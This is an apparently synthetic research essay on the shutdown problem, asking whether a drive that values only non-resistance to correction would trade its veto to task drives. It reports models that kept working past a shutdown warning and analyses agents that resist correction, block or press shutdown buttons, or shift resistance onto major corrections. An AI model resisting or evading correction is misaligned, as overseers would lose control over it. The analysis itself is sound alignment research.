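# Whether a drive that values only non-resistance to correction has anything to gain from internal trade

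## The claim that drives will trade, and the reply that one of them will not

Corrigibility is the disposition of an artificial agent to accept correction from the people responsible for it, where correction means any attempt by them to stop the agent, retrain it or change its goals. Resistance means any act by which the agent blocks, evades or undoes such an attempt, though people disagree about which acts count. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the four marks of a corrigible agent that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

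Much of the theory focuses on shutdown, the simplest correction. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement the problem would be easy, because a machine that did nothing would not try to prevent the press.

### Why an agent with a task might resist

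An agent that values only completing a task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it doesn't fear being switched off, because shutdown would leave the task undone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) models this as a small game. The AI picks an action and also chooses 1 (it will stop on request) or 0 (it will ignore the request). Stopping gives no reward because the goal goes unmet. If the human would object on seeing the action begin, the AI does best to begin it anyway and choose 0. That combination never gives less reward than the alternatives and sometimes gives more. Removing the option to ignore requests doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's best choice then becomes an action the paper labels "unplug".

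Thornley's theorem, which Thorstad sets out, reaches a similar conclusion. It concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses the button. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. An agent that ranks every prospect against every other avoids both only when the two prospects tie exactly, and a slight improvement to either breaks the tie.

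Of the theorem's six assumptions, the relevant one is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad doubts that this would be true of an agent that respects human preferences and has just been asked to stop. He compares such an agent to a dog that prefers to eat something foul it has found in the street, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. The request is also evidence, since people who ask a machine to stop probably have reason to think that letting it continue is dangerous. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to button-tampering directly. Thorstad replies that nobody would need to train it separately unless the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

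Evidence from real systems fits neither extreme. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) carried on to later problems in 88% to 95% of cases. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

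Thorstad's objection shows that a task goal alone does not determine how an agent will behave, because the agent may have other goals that give it reason not to resist. The objection does not establish how the agent will act when its goals conflict. Thorstad notes that the argument for resistance would have to specify how the agent balances conflicting goals. The dispute over internal trade is about how the agent does this.

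### Drives, vetoes and gaps

An agent with conflicting concerns can be described as a set of drives, each with its own ranking of outcomes. A task drive ranks outcomes by how some task or state of the world turns out, while a deference drive ranks them only by whether the agent resists correction. Under the veto rule, the agent leaves its default only if no drive objects. The default is what the agent does when the drives don't agree. This is a modelling assumption, and researchers dispute how well it fits trained systems. "Objects" and "agrees" are shorthand for how the agent's choices depend on several rankings at once.

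Researchers have applied this picture to shutdown. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* describes a corrigible agent as a possible compromise between one subagent that cares about the original goal and another that cares about achieving shutdown. John Wentworth and David Lorell gave each of two such subagents a veto in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. A deference drive differs from a drive for shutdown, since an agent that runs for a century without anyone asking it to stop satisfies the first completely but not the second.

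The trading argument depends on a few terms from the theory of preference, which a household robot can illustrate. The robot has two task drives, one for clean rooms and one for saving power. Each drive has a veto, and there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Rooms cleaned | Units of power saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

An agent's preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If the robot had only the cleaning drive, its preferences would be complete, with B first, A second and C third.

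A drive is indifferent between two plans only when it values them exactly equally. The cleaning drive is indifferent between two plans that each clean three rooms, but if one plan also sweeps an extra corner, it prefers that one.

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that survives such an improvement. If the robot has A, it will not switch to C, because the cleaning drive objects. If it has C, it will not switch to A, because the power-saving drive objects. Both drives still object if C is improved from one clean room to two. An agent with gaps like this has incomplete preferences.

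A strict improvement leaves every drive better off, as the move from A to B does. A weak improvement leaves at least one drive better off and none worse off, as when the robot cleans a fourth room and still saves one unit of power. The veto rule permits both kinds of move, because a drive that ranks two options equally has no reason to object to either.

No single score can represent this robot. If "no preference" meant "equal score", A would score the same as C, and C the same as B, so A and B would score the same. But both drives rank B above A. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies this reasoning to the shutdown button. People want the agent to spend resources on doing its job well instead of badly while it runs, but to spend nothing on moving between running and shutdown, in either direction, however well the job is going. That behaviour requires a gap between running and shutdown,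 so an agent that maximises one score cannot produce it.

Some researchers therefore try to build the gap in deliberately. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes an agent that ranks short courses of events against each other and long ones against each other, but has no preference between any short course and any long one. Writers differ on what such an agent does when it has no preference. It may pick at random, as in that paper's title, or it may refuse to give up either option for the other, which is what *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* means by "no preference" and what the veto rule produces.

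### The claim

If gaps were stable, they would offer a way to get a useful agent with no stake in whether its shutdown button is pressed. The claim is that they are unstable because the drives could still gain by trading with each other.

One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* pointed out that any drive with a veto could demand a proportional share of the gains by threatening to block everything. Each drive's vetoes block something another drive ranks highly, so each has something to offer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the drives can use a binding contract, randomised if necessary, to exchange some vetoes for others until the agent's preferences are complete. According to a view put forward in the same discussion, the result should be some sort of expected utility maximiser, an agent that scores every outcome and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average score.

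This would be bad for the shutdown button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that causes some presses and prevents others, keeping the overall frequency of shutdown the same while replacing outcomes in which it runs and does its job badly with outcomes in which it runs and does it well. By the agent's own preferences, that is a pure gain. A commenter there asked what the harm was if shutdown stayed just as likely. People want to decide when the button gets used, and this agent presses it when they would not and blocks it when they would.

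The claim implies that a deference drive will trade away its veto on resistance, as other drives trade away theirs. Task drives stand to gain from resistance whenever a correction would interrupt their tasks, so they have a motive to offer something in exchange for permission to resist.

### The reply

Nobody seems to have published the full reply, though parts of it appear in several places. The full argument is as follows.

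1. A drive gives up a veto only in a trade that leaves it better off by its own ranking.
2. The deference drive ranks outcomes only by whether the agent resists correction, so no difference in how tasks turn out makes it better or worse off.
3. Differences in how tasks turn out are all that the task drives have to offer.
4. So no offer from the task drives can leave the deference drive better off.
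5. So the deference drive keeps its veto, and the agent does not resist correction, whatever the other drives settle among themselves.

People who state the argument quickly tend to skip the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it. The deference drive places no value on tasks, so it gains nothing if other drives offer it tasks in a trade. To conclude that it gains nothing from any trade, we also need the premise that they can't offer anything else it values.

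The reply also allows for preferences to become complete. The task drives can still bargain freely with each other. An agent could end up with a complete ranking that protects correction if it compared options first by whether they involve resistance and used tasks only to break exact ties. Theorists call this lexical priority, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes something close to it, with shutdown commands taking strict priority over every other task. ("Non-Archimedean" means here that no quantity of the lesser good ever adds up to any of the greater.) If the agent's default already includes resistance, lexical priority moves the agent off that default. A veto can't do this, because it only stops the agent from leaving its default, and the task drives can use their own vetoes to keep it there.

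A long comment under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, apparently by Thornley, contains a closer version of the reply. It is that bargains and plans fill gaps in an agent's preferences but do not overturn strict preferences the agent already has. On Thornley's proposal, the agent already strictly prefers not resisting, because resistance uses up resources. In the comment's example, an agent that blocks the shutdown button loses one unit of utility in the first period and becomes more likely to run for longer. But for any given time of shutdown, early or late, an agent that left the button alone is one unit ahead. An agent trained to reject any option that does worse for every possible time of shutdown will therefore leave the button alone.

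This defence and the reply rest on different assumptions. Thornley's agent is safe because resistance does worse on every ranking the agent uses, which requires resistance to have some downside. The reply allows that resistance may have no downside and that every task drive may favour it, so it depends entirely on a single drive refusing to trade. That makes it the bolder argument, and it is most likely to fail in four places.

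The words "better off" in the first premise set a demanding standard. A contract that permits resistance makes the deference drive worse off, so it fails even under the weaker standard that a trade leave nobody worse off. But many changes involve nothing the drive counts as resistance, so it has no ground to object to them. Some of these changes may still leave people less able to correct the agent, or less inclined to try.

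"Better off" also needs a baseline, which is the agent's default behavior. If the agent resists no corrections by default, the deference drive already has its most preferred outcome, and no offer can improve on it. If the agent evades half of all corrections by default, the task drives can offer to evade fewer, which the deference drive values, so the third premise is false.

Whether the drive would trade also depends on how it values non-resistance. It might rule out every act of resistance, whatever the consequences. Or it might rank outcomes by the total amount of resistance over the agent's lifetime, and then it would have reason to accept a trade in which one act of resistance now prevents more resistance later.

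Finally, the second premise describes a drive that values only non-resistance. If the drive also cares even slightly whether the work gets finished, the task drives have something to offer it. It may then be willing to trade away its veto, and what it would accept in return depends on how it weighs finished work against resistance.

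## How a contract between drives completes the agent's preferences

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes the fullest case that drives will trade. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued instead that a committee whose members each hold a veto could keep gaps in its preferences indefinitely, because nobody could exploit them. Nate Soares persuaded him that this overlooked contracts between the members. Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to build a shutdownable agent then gave Wentworth a reason to work out the argument. He and Lorell offer it as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

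### The pizza committee

John and David have to share a pizza. They begin with cheese, which both like least, and then receive a few offers (the post suggests three) to swap their current topping for one chosen at random. They accept an offer if both prefer the new topping. Otherwise, one of them vetoes it. Their scores for the five toppings are as follows.

| Topping | David's score | John's score |
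|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy first and John ranks it last. So when their committee has mushroom, John blocks the switch to anchovy that David wants, and when it has anchovy, David blocks the switch to pepperoni that John wants.

John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. If both keep their promises, the committee acts on one complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

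Whether John and David both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that 100 runs without a contract end with mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. In 12 of the mushroom runs, the last offer was anchovy and John vetoed it. In 24 of the anchovy runs, the last offer was pepperoni and David vetoed it.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
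|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 190 | 200 |
| Only John's promise binds | 28 | 42 | 30 | 214 | 188 |
| Both promises always bind | 28 | 18 | 54 | 190 | 236 |
| John's always binds, David's half the time | 28 | 30 | 42 | 202 | 212 |

If both promises always bind, John gets the whole gain. David ends up where he started, and one more pepperoni offer would have left him worse off. Wentworth and Lorell address this by randomising the contract, so that a random draw settles whether each promise binds as soon as John and David sign. If John's always binds and David's binds half the time, 12 runs move into anchovy and 12 move out of it. Anchovy still comes up 30 times, and the only net change is that mushroom comes up 12 fewer times and pepperoni 12 more, which both John and David prefer.

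With these scores, both would gain from any contract in which David's promise binds more than a quarter of the time but not always. The contract that keeps anchovy at 30 has the advantage of working however strongly either of them feels. John could loathe anchovy and still gain, because he would eat it no more often than before.

Decision theorists make comparisons like this with a general principle called Stochastic Dominance. Roughly, one gamble is better than another if, for any standard you set, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome that meets it, and for some standard it is more likely to. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) treat this as a principle about what rationality requires us to prefer, and consider the harder case where some outcomes aren't ranked against each other. John and David each have a complete ranking, so the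 ordinary version is enough to show that each should want the contract.

However, John and David gain only on average. In 12 of the 100 runs, John gets anchovy when he would otherwise have had mushroom, and in another 12, David gets pepperoni when he would otherwise have had anchovy. The contract never changes a run's outcome from mushroom to pepperoni, because a committee that had mushroom and was offered pepperoni would have accepted without the contract. Each accepts a loss in some runs in return for a gain in others, so someone who refused to lose in any run would not sign.

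### From pizza to any agent with a gap

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete when there are three outcomes A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. For the committee, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The household robot also fits the definition, as does any agent with a preferential gap, as long as the slightly improved option is one that it might actually get. A is then the original option, B is the improved version, and C is the outcome that the agent can't rank against either.

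The pizza contract works for any such triple. Let p be the chance that the agent becomes willing to move from A to C, and q the chance that it becomes willing to move from C to B. C comes up more often as p rises and less often as q rises, with no sudden jumps. The next step is to find how often C comes up when p and q are both 1.

- If C comes up more often than it did originally, keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0, C comes up less often than it did originally, so at some value in between it comes up exactly as often.
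- If C comes up less often than it did originally, keep p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, C comes up more often than it did originally, so again some value in between restores the original frequency.

This uses the intermediate value theorem, by which a quantity that goes from below a level to above it without jumping must pass through that level. In the pizza example, anchovy falls to 18 when both promises bind, so p stays at 1. Anchovy then comes up 42 − 24q times, which equals 30 when q is one half.

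The construction always makes one of the two promises certain to bind, so the agent ranks C against at least one of A and B. If David's promise doesn't bind, for example, the committee still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but it now ranks both above mushroom and below sausage. We can therefore describe its choices by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same score.

The next part of the argument shows, more generally, that any agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete behaves as if it were maximising a score. The outcomes can be sorted into groups so that the agent has no preference between any two in the same group. Suppose the agent prefers some outcome t in one group to some outcome s in another, and let r be a second member of s's group. If the agent had no preference between r and t, then s, t and r would form a strongly incomplete triple, so it must prefer one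 of r and t to the other. It can't prefer r to t, because it would then also prefer r to s, which is in the same group as r. So it prefers t to r. Repeating this step shows that the agent prefers every outcome in t's group to every outcome in s's group. The groups therefore form a single order, and each outcome's score is its group's place in that order.

Scores like these only rank outcomes. They determine which outcomes the agent will swap for which, but not how it weighs one gamble against another or whether it combines the drives' scores in a weighted sum. This proof alone therefore does not show that the drives' bargain produces an expected utility maximiser.

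Wentworth and Lorell then combine the two results. If an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract improves on them, so the agent has a reason to change them. If they aren't, the agent already maximises a score. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, and that an agent must maximise utility to avoid dominated plans, which are worse by the agent's own preferences than some other plan it could have followed. They don't say which complete ranking the agent would settle on. Many rankings might work, and the drives would have to bargain over them and could fail to agree.

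One commenter objected that the randomised contract still wastes opportunities. Suppose offers to replace A with C arrive at an average rate of one, and offers to replace C with B at an average rate of three. The contract has the agent accept the first kind with probability p = 1 and the second with probability q = 1/3. An agent that gets one offer of each kind will then complete the move from A to B only a third of the time, although it prefers B. This is true, but the argument requires only that some contract be better than none, not that this one be the best available.

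### Agents that plan ahead

Thornley accepts that the veto rule can lead an agent into dominated plans, but he attributes this to the rule, not to the gaps in the agent's preferences. In a comment on the post, he proposed an alternative called the Caprice Rule. An agent following it discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every drive's ranking and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

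Suppose the committee can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but can't go straight from mushroom to pepperoni. Under the veto rule, it keeps the mushroom pizza. Under the Caprice Rule, it rules out keeping mushroom because it could end up with pepperoni, which both members prefer to mushroom. It takes the anchovy, and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. It has avoided the dominated plan without a contract, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

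Wentworth answered that this requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Wentworth suspected that the Caprice Rule relies on the unrealistic simplicity of small decision trees, diagrams of every choice and where it leads.

Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and the committee would accept it, then taking the anchovy gives the agent an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. By the scores above, David values that gamble at 2.5 and mushroom at 1, while John values both at 2. So the rule discards mushroom. If the chance of a pepperoni offer were any lower, John would lose on average by giving up mushroom, and the rule would allow either choice.

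This deals with uncertainty within a single run, but the gain in the original example comes from averaging across runs with different offers. To get that gain, the agent would have to choose a policy for all possible offers before the first one arrives. If it does, the Caprice Rule rules out using both vetoes, because ending up with 28, 30 and 42 is better on both rankings than 40, 30 and 30. But an agent that plans this early already does much of what the contract would have made it do.

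Another commenter suggested that the Caprice Rule also completes the agent's preferences, just more slowly, since each arbitrary choice constrains later ones. Thornley agreed that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, though that might take a very long time or never happen. He also conceded that an agent has no obvious reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. If it had no preference between x and y but comes to prefer x, it will choose x, and its earlier preferences give it no reason to object.

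Thornley also questions where the pressure to complete preferences would come from. An agent that foresees its options can avoid dominated plans by following the Caprice Rule. An agent that doesn't foresee them won't notice what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. John and David are an odd mixture of the two, because they consider only the current offer when they trade but look far ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that the foresight could come from elsewhere, such as a designer, evolution or the training process that shapes a model's preferences. Thornley responds that designers who can choose an agent's preferences can choose to leave gaps in them, although he grants that training might make this difficult.

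He also describes a case in which a designer seems to gain nothing by closing a gap. In pizza terms, a shortsighted committee chooses between anchovy and pepperoni. In half of all runs, taking pepperoni leads to an offer of anchovy with olives, which both members like as an extra. In the other half, taking anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni with olives. Committing the committee to one first choice doesn't help, because that choice is wrong half the time. But the designer could instead have the committee toss a coin for its first choice and always accept the second offer. It would then get olives in half of all runs instead of never, and eat anchovy and pepperoni as often as before. *Why Not Subagents?* uses the same trick, so the example counts against committing to one first choice but not against the general claim.

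*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives the defence of preference gaps a formal basis. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses and picks any that wasn't strictly dominated earlier by another of those plans. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable by following this rule, even under uncertainty, as long as its preferences don't form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

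If the proof is right, Wentworth and Lorell go too far when they say that avoiding dominated plans requires maximising utility. Petersen traces the error to their set-up, in which the committee considers only its next step and gives up what it has only for something it prefers.

Wentworth was not satisfied, because on his reading an agent that follows the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, he cares about what the agent does, not how many plans it could have picked. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay. Petersen also proves that repeated choices never close all the gaps. They close none unless options appear that the agent had not thought of.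 Some gaps may then close, but under certain conditions at least one option from each group of comparable options stays open to arbitrary choice. That still allows a plan that involves pressing or blocking the shutdown button, which is Wentworth's worry.

In the same exchange, Wentworth and Petersen disagreed about who benefits from a contract. Wentworth suggested that if subagents would trade to act on more complete preferences, then a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit itself to act the same way, though he had not worked out the mathematics. Petersen's proof rules out any commitment that would make the whole agent predictably better off than his rule already does, so he asked for a case in which the agent itself, not just its subagents, strictly prefers to commit. A gain for the subagents need not be one that the agent prefers. This objection is weaker for an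 agent that follows the veto rule, because the pizza contract is an improvement according to every ranking the committee has. Petersen thinks collusion is the main initial obstacle to building an agent with gaps in its preferences out of subagents.

The Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule do little to help a deference drive, because they preserve preference gaps without preserving each drive's veto. Suppose an agent can accept a correction and leave its task half done, or resist and finish it. The deference drive ranks acceptance higher and the task drive ranks resistance higher, so neither option dominates the other, and both rules allow the agent to resist. Thornley's full proposal needs further requirements to prevent this. The claim that a deference drive will refuse to trade is about an agent that gives its drives vetoes, the kind of agent Wentworth and Lorell's contract was made for.

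### What the contract needs

The promises have to bind, because John would rather veto anchovy when it turns up, and David would rather veto pepperoni. David would also like to draw again if his random draw goes against him. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that a single agent commits itself in advance or modifies its own preferences, so that it can no longer use the old veto. An agent that can do neither has no obvious way to hold its drives to a bargain.

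A fixed promise may also be too crude. If many people are offering sausage for mushroom, John and David have a reason to take mushroom now and swap it later, but that reason weakens as time runs out. The paper suggests that the drives would then have to agree on a policy that adapts to the time left and to new information.

The drives also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Suppose John expects 12 anchovy offers in the mushroom runs but David expects only 5. David would expect to lose 2 points over 100 runs from the contract in which his promise binds half the time, so he would refuse it. They could still agree on one in which it binds a third of the time. If their beliefs were further apart, no randomised contract of this kind would suit both, though Wentworth and Lorell point out that differing beliefs also make bets and insurance possible. One commenter added that even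 free contracts can fail, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, when traders each have private information about what a deal is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

The contract works only if each kind of offer has some chance of occurring. If nobody ever offers anchovy to a committee with mushroom, John's promise is worth nothing to David, and David has no reason to promise anything in return. Irreversible changes can produce the same problem. One commenter imagined outcomes in which either John or David is dead. A contract that requires John to die first can't compensate him by bringing him back to life. Permanent shutdown could block a chain of trades within an agent in the same way.

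Finally, each party has to gain something. John signs because he prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and without that preference he would have no reason to let anchovy through. In a comment listing problems the post left out, the post's authors say that true indifference "might require some special handling", using an example in which John is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy.

The outcome then depends on how the veto works. If a change needs both members to prefer it, John can block anchovy, and he loses nothing by giving up that veto in exchange for pepperoni. If a change only needs nobody to object, the committee takes the anchovy without a contract, so David gets what he wanted and John has nothing left to trade for pepperoni. The comment suggests the problem might disappear if John looked ahead, because he would then care which offers each topping could lead to.

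A deference drive is indifferent much more often than John, because it ranks any two outcomes with the same amount of resistance as equal. Consider an agent with a deference drive and a cleaning drive, and these three outcomes:

- A: the agent accepts correction and cleans one room.
- B: the agent accepts correction and cleans two rooms.
- C: the agent resists correction and cleans five rooms.

If the agent makes any change that no drive objects to, it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of the others, because the drives disagree. Its preferences are therefore strongly incomplete, and the contract can be built as before. Under the contract, the agent starts resisting in some runs that would have ended in A. It stops resisting in an equal number of runs that would have ended in C, and these now end in B.

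The cleaning drive gains from this contract. Total resistance stays the same, so the deference drive neither gains nor loses if it cares only about that total. The contract is therefore only a weak improvement for the drives together, and the cleaning drive alone has a reason to sign it. The cleaning drive's gain depends on the agent already resisting in some runs, because otherwise the agent would have no resistance to give up in exchange.

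## When the default already gives the drive all it wants

If the agent resists no corrections by default, the task drives have no resistance to trade away. In this case, the core of the reply takes only three steps to prove.

### The proof

Let R be the number of corrections the agent resists, and let E[R] be its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Let the deference drive's utility be D = −E[R]. Since R is never negative, D is at most zero.

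1. The default contains no resistance, so there D = 0, the highest value D can take.
2. No contract can raise D above zero, so no contract leaves the deference drive better off, and none is a strict improvement.
3. Any contract that introduces some chance of resistance makes E[R] positive and D negative. The deference drive is then worse off than under the default, so it vetoes the contract.

None of these steps depends on how much the task drives gain. A contract that adds a one-in-a-million chance of resisting one correction fails even if it would complete every task the agent will ever have. Randomising doesn't help either. The pizza contract set its probabilities to keep outcome C as likely as before. If C is an outcome in which the agent resists, and C never happens by default, then the agent must also never resist under a contract that keeps C's probability the same.

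The proof doesn't need the reply's third premise, that the task drives have only task outcomes to offer, because D would be at its maximum whatever they offered. But the proof does depend on what the agent expects to do by default. Suppose the agent would resist no corrections by default but wrongly expects to resist 30. A contract to resist only 10 would then look like an improvement, and the agent would end up resisting more corrections than it would have without the contract.

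When the default does include resistance, the deference drive likewise vetoes any contract with a higher E[R] than the default. This caps only the total expected resistance, so the task drives can still bargain over which corrections to resist.

### Minor and major corrections

Suppose people will issue 100 corrections. Fifty are minor, such as a request to use a different file format, and resisting each one is worth 1 unit to the task drive. The other fifty are major, such as an order to abandon a project, and resisting each one is worth 10 units. By default, the agent resists 30 of the minor corrections and none of the major ones.

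| What the agent resists | Corrections resisted | Value to the task drive | Who gains over the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minor (default) | 30 | 30 | n/a |
| 3 major | 3 | 30 | Deference drive only |
| 10 major | 10 | 100 | Both |
| 29 major | 29 | 290 | Both |
| 30 major | 30 | 300 | Task drive only |

The contract to resist 10 major corrections cuts resistance by two thirds and more than triples the task drive's gain, so both drives accept it. Both would also accept any contract to resist between 4 and 29 major corrections and no others.

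By the deference drive's count, the agent has become more deferential, since it now accepts 90 corrections instead of 70. The people issuing the corrections would probably disagree, because every major correction worked before the contract and one in five now fails. In return, the agent accepts more of their corrections about file formats.

If the default contains no resistance, the same contract raises total resistance from 0 to 10, so the deference drive vetoes it. It would also veto a contract to resist a single major correction, even if resisting it were worth 1,000 units to the task drive.

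A default that is nearly free of resistance gives much less protection than one that is completely free of it. Suppose the agent resists one minor correction by default. The task drive can offer to trade that for a 90% chance of resisting a major correction that matters ten times as much to it. Expected resistance falls from 1 to 0.9, and the task drive's expected gain rises from 1 to 9. The remaining resistance tends to move to the correction that would set the task drive back most, which may well be shutdown.

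These trades are possible because the deference drive counts all corrections equally and the task drive doesn't. Suppose the deference drive instead counted each major correction as w minor ones. It would then accept resistance to 10 major corrections in exchange for compliance with 30 minor ones only if w were below 3. The task drive could respond by asking to resist fewer major corrections, and if the drives can randomise, some swap benefits both whenever w is below 10. At 10 or above, the task drive's gain from resisting major corrections instead of minor ones can't make up for the deference drive's loss. A designer could therefore block these trades by choosing the right weights, but would need to know in advance how much the task drive would gain from resisting each correction, which a default with no resistance doesn't require.

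### A satisfied subagent that vetoes everything

Wentworth and Lorell treat a drive that already has all it wants as a design problem. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, they describe an agent that acts twice. Between the two actions, someone may press a shutdown button. One of the agent's two subagents maximises a utility function for ordinary work, and the other maximises one for shutting down. Unless both agree on an action, the agent takes a default action.

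The work subagent plans as though no one will press the button, and the shutdown subagent plans as though someone will. Both plan as though nothing in the world can influence whether anyone presses it.

Each subagent is certain whether the button will be pressed, so it bets all its influence on that outcome. The work subagent therefore controls the second action if the button stays unpressed, and the shutdown subagent controls it if someone presses the button. The first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. This should stop the agent from building a successor that works and never shuts down, because the shutdown subagent would veto it. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the agent won't manipulate the button, though they are least confident in this claim.

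The bet requires both subagents to want something the default doesn't provide, so Wentworth and Lorell assume that the default is not the best case for either. They point out that this assumption is hard to satisfy. The obvious safe default is to do nothing, but if the shutdown subagent can't get anything better than that, it "would just always veto and be quite happy doing nothing", and the agent would be useless.

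One commenter gave an example with an agent that can invest. The default yields 0 in every period, while investing yields -1 in the first period and 10 in every later period. People would usually want the agent to invest, but a subagent that is sure of shutdown in the second period expects only the loss, so it vetoes the investment. A reply in the thread correctly noted that the subagents have different utility functions, so a loss for the work subagent need not be a loss for the shutdown subagent. However, the proposal then depends on finding a shutdown utility function that allows useful work.

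A deference drive can have all it wants without causing this problem. It ranks all plans without resistance equally, so it is as satisfied with investing as with doing nothing. Under the veto rule, it has no grounds to object. But if the agent left its default only when every drive preferred to, as the pizza committee does, a satisfied deference drive would block all work, just as the shutdown subagent does. *Why Not Subagents?* also suggests assuming a small "bid/ask spread", a minimum gain that an agent requires before it will trade. No trade could give that gain to a deference drive already at its maximum. The reply therefore needs a rule that treats indifference as consent, but that rule creates other problems by allowing weak improvements.

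In practice, a shutdown subagent is a task drive whose task is being switched off. It can gain from bargaining, for example by getting a more thorough shutdown, and it has no stake in whether the agent accepts retraining. When a commenter asked whether it would let the agent remove the shutdown button, the answer was yes, because it acts as though the button will be pressed regardless. A deference drive would veto the removal because it is clearly resistance. The shutdown subagent's use is in preventing successors that can't be shut down.

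The deference drive also doesn't need false beliefs about the button. Commenters noted that the two subagents' false certainty might distort their other beliefs, and that an outsider with accurate beliefs could win money by betting against the agent.

Still, the choice of default matters as much for the deference drive as it does for Wentworth and Lorell. Doing nothing isn't resistance when people only need the agent to stay out of the way, but it could be when a correction requires the agent's help, such as handing over a password. An agent whose default is to continue its current task will resist whenever someone tells it to stop.

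### Why Nash's formula gives no answer

A veto determines which contracts a drive can block, but not which of the remaining contracts the drives will choose. The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, states it for two parties with utilities v₁ and v₂, who get d₁ and d₂ if they fail to agree. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

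(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂), subject to v₁ ≥ d₁ and v₂ ≥ d₂.

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. It never picks an agreement when another would be better for both parties, it treats parties in identical positions the same way, it doesn't depend on the units of utility, and its choice doesn't change if some of the rejected options are removed.

In the example with 30 minor corrections, the task drive gets the most from any given amount of resistance if the agent resists only major corrections. If the agent resists k of them, the deference drive gains 30 − k and the task drive gains 10k − 30. The product (30 − k)(10k − 30) is highest at k = 16.5, which a coin toss between 16 and 17 achieves on average. Average resistance then falls from 30 to 16.5 and the task drive's value rises from 30 to 165, but a third of the major corrections now fail.

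The result changes if the drives also have ordinary work to agree on. If agreeing would let the agent do another 400 units' worth of work that involves no resistance, the product becomes (30 − k)(370 + 10k), which is highest at k = 0. The task drive now has so much to lose from disagreement that it gives up resistance entirely. But the deference drive can win this concession only by threatening to block work it doesn't care about. It can't make that threat if it objects only to contracts that make it worse off, as in the proof above.

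When the default contains no resistance, the formula can't rank the available contracts. The deference drive can't gain, and the constraint rules out any contract that makes it lose, so its gain is zero in every contract that remains. The product is then also zero, however well the task drive does. Suppose the agent cleans one room by default and could clean two or five without resisting anything. The task drive's gains from cleaning one, two and five rooms are 0, 1 and 4, but multiplying each by zero gives all three options the same score.

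Dropping the constraint makes things worse. A contract that leaves the deference drive and the task drive each 10 units worse off has a product of +100, so the formula ranks it above every contract that harms neither drive.

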